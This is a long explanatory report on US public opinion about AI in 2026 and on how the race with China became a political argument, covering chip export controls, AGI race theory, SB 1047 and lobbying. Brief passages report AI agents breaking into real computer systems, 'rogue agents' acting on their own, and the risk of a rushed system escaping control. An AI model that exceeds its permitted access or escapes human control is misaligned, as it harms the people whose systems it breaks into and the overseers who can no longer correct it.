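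Roser used only surveys with random samples and left out polls of volunteers. As a warning, he cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, although the company adjusts its results to match the population. Its trend is more trustworthy than any single figure, because any bias in the panel probably affects both the earliest and the latest results.

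Polls with different wording point in the same direction. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in early March 2026, 57% thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the reverse. Only 26% viewed AI favourably, a lower share than for any other subject NBC asked about except Iran (The Washington Times, 2026).

### What people worry about

In October 2026, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans to rate particular risks from the growth of AI. The results appear in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026):

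| Risk | Share who rated it high |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

At least 38% must have rated both hacking and job losses as high risks, which is further evidence that many people hold several fears at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), for example, was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films and felt that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

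Fear for jobs has grown quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete was much lower, though it also rose, from 21% to 30%. Most people apparently expect others to lose their jobs, which may help explain why such a strong belief has had so little political effect.

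Many of the other worries are about what AI does to people's minds and relationships. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the erosion of human abilities was the most prominent theme when Pew asked people to explain the risks in their own words. One teacher wrote that AI was "slowly taking over" children's curiosity, creativity and capacity to solve problems. Bonk (2026), in *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds*, singles out the effects on human relationships and on the news.

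Privacy concerns are clearest in medicine. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that about half of adults expected AI to worsen the security of patients' health information, and about half expected it to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet about three in ten thought it could make healthcare easier to get, and people were evenly split on whether patients' health would improve.

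In a Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September 2026, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks later, 33% of Americans in the Ipsos survey saw a high risk of extinction. These findings can both be true, because people can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the 73% into 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the first group is close in size to the third of Americans in the Ipsos survey. This suggests that roughly a third of the public is seriously afraid of extinction and another third expresses some concern when asked.

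In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52% said their greater concern was humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The warnings that month had been largely about agents acting on their own, so most of the public had not adopted the campaigners' account of the danger. Some of those warnings came from the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% had little or no trust.

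### Electricity bills and data centres

Public dislike of AI has hurt the industry most through opposition to data centres. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 24% supported one. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The interviewers read out only those three reasons, so the results don't show how many people were opposed simply because they disliked AI.

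Some of the opposition to data centres is probably about AI itself, beyond the resistance that any large, noisy building meets. In the October survey reported by ABC News, about two thirds opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States, and opposition to one nearby was only somewhat higher. If people objected only to noise and water use, they should have been content to see data centres built in another state. Electricity prices could also explain some of the nationwide opposition, because a data centre can raise bills well beyond the town where it stands.

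Data centres also give people something local to oppose, so diffuse pessimism does not have to mean passivity. Residents have no vote on a language model, but they can object to a building at the hearing a planning board has to hold. Developers dropped a record number of data centre projects in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures that Axios cites.

### What people say without prompting

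Almost nobody named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, even in the month of the warnings, and AI ranked low among voting issues before the midterms.

When pollsters mention only AI and let people describe the risks themselves, the answers vary. The erosion of human abilities ranked first in Pew's survey, but fear of losing control was also prominent, and a notable share of people mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam pointed out to Wiblin that no comparable film had prepared people to fear smartphones. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll in several countries in which many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. People therefore already have the idea of losing control before pollsters question them, though it comes to mind only once somebody mentions AI.

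The figures are highest when the pollster names the danger or the remedy, as in AP-NORC's October question about keeping AI under human control. About as many people in that poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and respondents could call both important without giving anything up. A question that made people choose between human control and lower rent would be a much better guide to how they might vote.

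Party politics may help keep AI low on the list. In the NBC poll, 20% thought the Republicans were better on AI and 19% the Democrats. Most of the rest saw no difference or thought both were inadequate. These voters have little reason to choose a candidate because of AI, however much it worries them.

That may be changing, because the parties have begun to differ in how worried they are. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In Pew's June survey the gap was smaller, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In the ABC News survey, Republicans narrowly called AI good for society (51% to 47%), while 63% of Democrats called it bad.

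### More use and more dislike

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has worsened. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but that 40% expected AI to harm society and 16% expected it to benefit society. Quinnipiac found that 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

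This is odd, because people who use AI generally think better of it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of Americans who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries in which frequent users also tended to trust AI more and worry about it less. If using AI made people like it, its reputation should have improved as more people used it.

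Liking AI may lead people to use it, rather than the reverse. Early users would then be enthusiasts, and those who started in 2025 and 2026 would include many who needed it for work or could no longer avoid it. A Gallup scientist told Gault that the survey could not show which came first.

People may also judge AI's effect on their own lives separately from its effect on society. In the October survey, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. A bookkeeper who finishes work early thanks to an AI assistant can still expect it to put other bookkeepers out of work. This kind of pessimism is unlikely to fade as the products improve, because the improvements that make an assistant more useful to workers also make it more capable of replacing them.

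Young adults fit this description best. Most of them use chatbots, and Pew Research Center notes that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. They also have the longest working lives ahead of them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of those born before 1946.

### Experts and the public

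Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts in 2024 and found them far more hopeful about AI than the public was. The Next Web (2026) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A larger share of the public, 44%, expected a positive effect on medical care. According to Wiblin, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses.

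People in the industry often assume that the gap will close as the public learns more. The experts do know more about how AI works, but this gives them no special knowledge of the labour market, and many of them earn their living from AI. They may also misjudge how other people live. Nearly 80% thought that Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of Americans said they did. (Some of that difference arises because people do not always notice when they are using AI.)

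Pew has some evidence against another common reply, that people fear every new technology at first. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% said they liked having access to so much information, and one complaint was about slow connections. Yam called comparing the internet with AI "apples and oranges", partly because people chose to go online, whereas AI appears in their work and their children's schools whether they want it or not.

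The experts' optimism should also be measured again, because Pew surveyed them two years before AI agents broke into real computer systems and more than a thousand AI lab employees signed a letter about slowing down. The experts already agreed with the public in 2024 that neither the government nor the companies could be trusted to regulate AI well.

### More hopeful countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and only Italy matched them, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. The 2026 Gallup and Microsoft survey found that negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

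Hope is strongest in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the poll that GZERO Media reported, Nigerians were the most positive about what AI would do for society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. GZERO connects the difference to economic expectations. White-collar workers in rich countries see AI as a threat to their jobs, while people in developing countries more often hope it will bring growth.

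That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit South Korea well, a rich country with many office workers and one of the lowest levels of concern. A Gallup scientist offered Gault another possibility, that people who are already anxious about their lives or their country may answer questions about AI more negatively. This could apply to Palestine and perhaps to the United States. If so, some of the pessimism about AI in the polls reflects a more general pessimism.

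People who are less concerned about AI are not always enthusiastic about it either. In the 25-country survey, a median of 42% felt equally concerned and excited, more than the 34% who were mainly concerned. YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role over the next decade. The most common answer reported in *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* was "cautious", at 22%.

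Internationally, however, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Axios cites. The term "diffuse pessimism" therefore applies mainly to the United States and a few other Western countries.

### Before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 are a test of whether Americans' worry is alarm or diffuse pessimism, since only alarm should have risen that month.

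Some headlines suggested a surge in concern. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. But one poll cannot show the change that "now" implies. Reuters reported a new high in anxiety on 22 September (*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

Quinnipiac's polling is more useful because it repeated a question. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In late September, after more than two weeks of news about rogue agents and human extinction, the figures were 53% and 34%. This suggests that the warnings did not change what most people expect from AI in their own lives.

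But a single pair of polls can't show that opinion stood still:

- The March result had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, the margin for the change between them is nearly 5 points, so a real rise of two points would be consistent with these figures.
- Six months passed between the polls. Pessimism could have eased over the summer and returned in September.
- The question was about daily life. Someone might become much more afraid of extinction in 2035 without expecting more trouble from AI this week.

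The last of these matters most. Quinnipiac's March release contains no question about human survival. Without an earlier figure to compare with the 73%, it is unclear whether fear of extinction rose in September, or by how much.

In a second pair of polls, from Reuters and Ipsos, the share calling AI bad for humanity did rise, from 47% in August to 52% in December, according to Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026). Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that 13% saw a positive effect on society. The rise could have come from the September warnings, but also from other events between the two polls, including an election campaign with heavy advertising about data centres and, more recently, failures in major transport and banking systems.

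Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults shows more clearly which worries grew. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park et al., 2026) reports sharp increases in the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and school education, with young adults driving both. Neither worry has much to do with rogue agents, even though people had spent a month hearing about the end of humanity. This is what we would expect if their pessimism was diffuse.

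More people in that survey also thought AI was advancing too fast. The warnings may have contributed to this, since the company heads had just asked for a slower pace. But the belief was already widespread. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and in May, 71% told YouGov that it was moving too fast. The AP-NORC figure of 64% in October came from a different pollster, so we can't tell from it whether opinion had changed since the spring.

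Most people wanted AI development to slow down but not stop permanently. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found support for slowing AI but not for stopping it, and optimism about scientific advances. That optimism doesn't strictly fit diffuse pessimism. Many Americans expect AI to help with cancer research but still think they will be worse off overall.

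Quinnipiac could learn more by asking about survival again once the warnings are out of the news. If the 73% falls sharply while the 53% holds steady, the September fear was temporary alarm on top of a steadier pessimism. If neither figure changes, fear of extinction has probably become part of Americans' general pessimism about AI.

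## How the race with China became a political argument

Since 2017, American executives and politicians have cited the race with China as a reason to fund research, admit more immigrants, buy military software, restrict or promote chip exports, and reject safety rules. The argument can support all of these policies, even though some contradict each other, because people mean different things by "winning" and because the strongest version of the argument depends on predictions about AGI that many people who make it don't share.

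### A Chinese plan and an American commission, 2017–2021

China's government published its AI plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in "some technologies and applications" by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage", so the talk of rivalry did not come only from Americans. But they also wrote at length about industry, an ageing population and public services, and admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results.

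In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and of a Pentagon advisory board, described China's AI plan to an audience in Washington. He said that, by the Chinese government's own timetable, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address*, 2017). He overstated the 2025 goal, which covered only some technologies. When someone asked for his own forecast, he said he expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries might be level. Defense One reported his remarks under a less cautious headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

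Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", though he compared the moment to Sputnik. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research (which Trump's budget proposed to cut) and easier immigration for talented computer scientists, including Iranians, whom he wanted "working for Alphabet and Google". He did not mind whether fear or ambition produced these policies, saying "I don't care how we get there".

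Five months later, Mark Zuckerberg used the rivalry to argue about regulation at a Senate hearing. The senators had called him to explain what Facebook had done with people's data, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. China had no part in that. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the most detailed critical history of the argument, quotes him as calling Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warning that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as face recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He did not reject all rules. In the same hearing, he promised to extend worldwide the special controls that European law required for face recognition (CNN, 2018).

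Companies that sold software to the armed forces made a similar case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2022, Scale won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million.

The argument gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in a 2018 defence bill and Schmidt chaired. Its 15 members included executives, academics and security specialists. The commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* contains the "uncomfortable message" that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". In its final report, which The Washington Times (2021) covered that March, the commission wrote that "we must win the AI competition". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise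 in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

These arguments concerned markets and military strength. None of them depended on AGI, and they would have made sense even if AI had improved only slowly after 2017.

### The chip controls of October 2022

President Biden's administration took up the commission's interest in export controls and went much further. In October 2022, it restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and American technical support. The rules covered any manufacturer, including foreign ones, that used specified American software or technology, as Farrell and Newman explain in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*. Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, said this covered every such chip "on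 the planet". The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

Farrell and Newman describe the controls as a response to China's military ambitions. Transformer adds a second motive, fear that China would reach AGI first. It notes that Jason Matheny, one of the officials who laid the groundwork for the controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Several of these officials had worked at CSET, the centre that counted uses of the race frame in the news. But Transformer also reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. Fear of AGI therefore better explains why the administration kept tightening the rules than why it introduced them.

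### How competition became a race to AGI

The strong version of the argument has three steps:

1. AGI is near.
2. Progress will then be sudden, because AI will do the research that improves AI.
3. Whoever gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined such an advantage as enough for "complete world domination", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, recall.

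The argument depends mostly on its second step, that a small lead in AI could become a large one. At an ordinary pace of progress, a six-month American lead over China would hardly matter, since China would have the same systems six months later. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that a century of technological progress could take place within a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The gap could also grow, because the leader's AI would already be improving itself while the other side still depended on human researchers.

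*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how a lead in AI is supposed to become military dominance. The leader would use its systems to design new weapons, find cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and build missile defences that make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It could then force every other country to give up its AI programme, which would make the lead permanent.

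Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted all three steps in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", thought that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. He also wanted the United States, once it was clearly winning, to offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

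Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is milder. He too thought very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 and that democracies might make their lead last. But he largely dropped the second step, since he expected AI to compress decades of progress into several years and rejected a transformation within days. He also replaced the single winner with an alliance of democracies, which would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals and share the benefits with countries that sided with it.

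Two countries can end up racing for the same reason as Northgate and its rival company, even if both would be better off holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this dilemma as a simple game. Here the players are the United States and China, and the first number in each pair is the American payoff. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | China holds back | China races |
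|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of China. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

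Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this leaves out much of the danger of racing. A rushed system might escape control and harm everyone, which can be represented by subtracting 2 from both countries' payoffs whenever either one races. If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding back. Each country should now do whatever it expects the other to do, so an American speech announcing that the race has begun could help start one.

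Other critics doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. An article in Lawfare points out that military technologies have usually spread quickly to other countries, and that software is easier to copy than most. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that leads have been short so far, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over its own development, the case Aschenbrenner had in mind.

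The argument also assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect AI to cause extinction largely agree with believers in the race about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether people can control it. Changing one's mind about control can turn the strongest case for winning the race into the strongest case for stopping it, and someone who is unsure, as Amodei seems to be, can find both cases persuasive.

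### The same race, with more exports

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order because it had hobbled American companies. Amodei instead used the release to argue for stricter chip controls.

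Both supporters and opponents of the export controls could cite DeepSeek's chips as evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a model made for the Chinese market to comply with the American limits. Supporters could call the H800 a loophole, which the government closed in late 2023. Opponents could reply that scarcity had led Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the restrictions "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation" as to have contained it. R1 could not settle the dispute, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

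The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the race official policy. The plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described victory as "non-negotiable", according to International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code*. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more use of AI by the government. It also sought to discourage state AI laws and promote the export of American AI "stacks", meaning chips, models and the software that connects them.

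By then, some of Trump's advisers had dropped all three steps of the AGI argument. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which amounts to a large market share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this a race, just as they would not speak of a GDP race.

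The two ideas of victory lead to opposite policies on chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the military version to building nuclear weapons and the economic version to securing oil. If AGI is close and decisive, selling chips to China is reckless, and even friendly countries need watching in case they pass chips on to China. If it is not, every blocked sale loses revenue and gives China another reason to make its own chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

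By September 2025, the administration planned to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei said this was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control but wanted American technology to spread "out into the world". Nvidia, which had the most to sell, called export controls "misguided".

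Trump's party did not abandon the older policy altogether. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, held a hearing in April 2026 on chip smuggling, which he called "a pervasive threat".

A month later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made another version of the argument, calling for tighter controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It still held that transformative AI was close and that a lead would compound, but objected that the word "race" gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expected a continuing contest over who develops the best models, who uses them most, who sells them abroad, and whose society copes best with the upheaval.

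| Version | Is AGI near? | Will progress be sudden? | What does the leader gain? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and NSCAI, 2017–2021 | Not needed | Not needed | Economic and military strength | Research money, military AI |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Decisive advantage | Vast data centres |
| Amodei, 2024 | Yes | Fast, but over years | Lasting lead for an alliance | Fast development, chip controls |
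| Sacks and Krishnan, 2025 | No, says Krishnan | Dropped | Market share | Exports, fewer rules |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Increasingly fast | A compounding lead, no final victory | Tighter chip controls |

Superville and Tang reported that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins. That claim fits any of these meanings, so he did not have to specify one.

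### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first US bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its final version mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, check whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused such harm.

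Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for the website stopsb1047.com. The site urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Opponents also thought that Congress should set the rules for AI, and that fear of lawsuits would stop developers from releasing models that anyone could download and modify.

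The claim that requiring safety tests in California would give China the lead in AI depends on several assumptions, which Abiri identifies in arguments of this kind. One is that the rules would slow companies down considerably. That looks doubtful for the biggest developers, because they had promised the White House a year earlier that they would test their models. It is more plausible for companies that publish their models, since they cannot recall a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Abiri also argues that clear rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, but his main examples come from environmental regulation, such as rules on car exhaust, and may be a poor guide to AI.

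The time lost to testing would also have to matter in the long run. If rivals copy each advance within months, a few weeks of testing make little lasting difference. The delay would be serious if a small lead could decide everything, as Aschenbrenner believed. But Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity as a "category error", while calling Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". His position makes sense only if AI is so powerful that losing the race would be a catastrophe, yet safe enough that the winner needs no special precautions.

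Finally, the extra speed would have to make the country safer than the tests would. If an American company releases an untested model that helps people attack power grids, China could use it without winning any race. Abiri therefore thinks deregulation fails by its own standard of national security. A defender of deregulation could answer that a Chinese company would soon release a similar model anyway, so the American test wouldn't protect anyone for long.

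Not everyone who accepted the race opposed the bill. Anthropic, which wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, who had his own AI company, supported it.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored where people used them. The China argument may have contributed to the pressure on him, but his stated reason doesn't suggest that it was decisive. The veto also did not keep China far behind in AI, since DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

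### Federal lobbying and the super PACs

Opponents of state regulation then took the argument to Washington. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Ted Cruz, one of its champions in the Senate, argued that beating China should take priority over regulation. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a large exception to the pattern described by Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

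OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan relied especially heavily on the argument and mentioned China more than 30 times. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the final deadline in China's 2017 plan, and used the competition to support faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and freer access to copyrighted works for training. Extended to copyright, the argument implies that a novelist who wants payment for her books is an obstacle to national security.

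Companies also spent money to persuade voters. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the need to protect "America's competitive edge". Its head said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

The largest sums went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. According to Transformer, the group aimed to back candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and to fight policies that might hand China "global AI superiority". Meta started two more super PACs, one for California and one for other states.

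In February 2026, Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports both AI safety rules and chip export controls. Voters could therefore hear some donors argue that regulation would help China win, and others argue that the country needed regulation and should stop selling chips to China.

### Interest and conviction

Companies usually cite the race to support policies that suit their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, thinks America wins by selling them, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants to deny them chips. Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon and urged it to buy more AI. Aschenbrenner set up a hedge fund shortly after his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Before joining the White House, David Sacks had invested in several of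 the companies his policies affect. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of an arms race "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government support.

According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

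In other cases, the match between interest and opinion is weaker evidence of self-interested motives than it looks. Aschenbrenner may have started his fund because he believed what he wrote in his essay. Matheny and other officials behind the chip controls had no product to sell. People who think that China's government is dangerous are also more likely to take jobs at companies that say so. Still, the pattern means that listeners can't tell from "we must beat China" which policy to choose, because each company supplies its own answer.

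A good deal of evidence supports the security concern. China's 2017 plan explicitly linked AI to national defence. Anthropic describes how police in Xinjiang have used face recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities, and argues that dictatorships have been limited by their need for large numbers of willing human enforcers, a limit that powerful AI would remove. It also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

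Its strongest example is its own Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as usual. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to search American infrastructure for weaknesses before anyone had repaired them. This worry depends only on a lead of a few months, not on AGI or world domination.

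Another reason Anthropic wants a wide lead is that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety tests and governments to delay rules. The campaign against SB 1047 took almost the opposite position, treating the lead as too fragile to risk on testing. Critics can therefore ask Anthropic how large the lead must be before the company will use it to slow down.

Some critics of the race argument accept much of it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the competition is real and "the risks are genuine", but doubts that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage. Transformer also concedes that some who make the argument are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

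The critics have positions of their own. Transformer based much of its history on a paper whose authors include Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who has called the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses this, and also that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which helped shape Biden's policy on China. The foundation has therefore funded both some of the thinking behind the race to AGI and the best-known attack on it. Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's co-authors, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence.

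These ties matter most when the critics judge motives, because a writer who wants the two countries to cooperate has a reason to see the race as salesmanship. They matter less when the critics cite documents such as OpenAI's submission, because anyone can check how often it mentions China.

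## Whether China is racing to AGI

The strongest American arguments for racing assume that China is also trying to reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", thinks this assumption is wrong. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

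In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's government is not trying to reach AGI first. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. They accept that the two countries will go on competing in AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he also calls it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

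Judging by the public evidence, they are mostly right about the government. The evidence about Chinese companies is more mixed, and there is hardly any about the armed forces.

### AGI in Chinese policy documents

| Date | Central government text | What it contains about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan | One mention, as a subject for mathematical research |
| Spring 2023 | Statement from a Politburo meeting | A call to develop it |
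| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Nothing |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A promise to "explore development paths" for it |

The AI+ Initiative is China's most detailed national plan for AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to spread AI through almost every industry by 2035, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer reports that the text never refers to AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. This approach fits a widely used technology like electricity better than a weapon that only the first country to build it can use.

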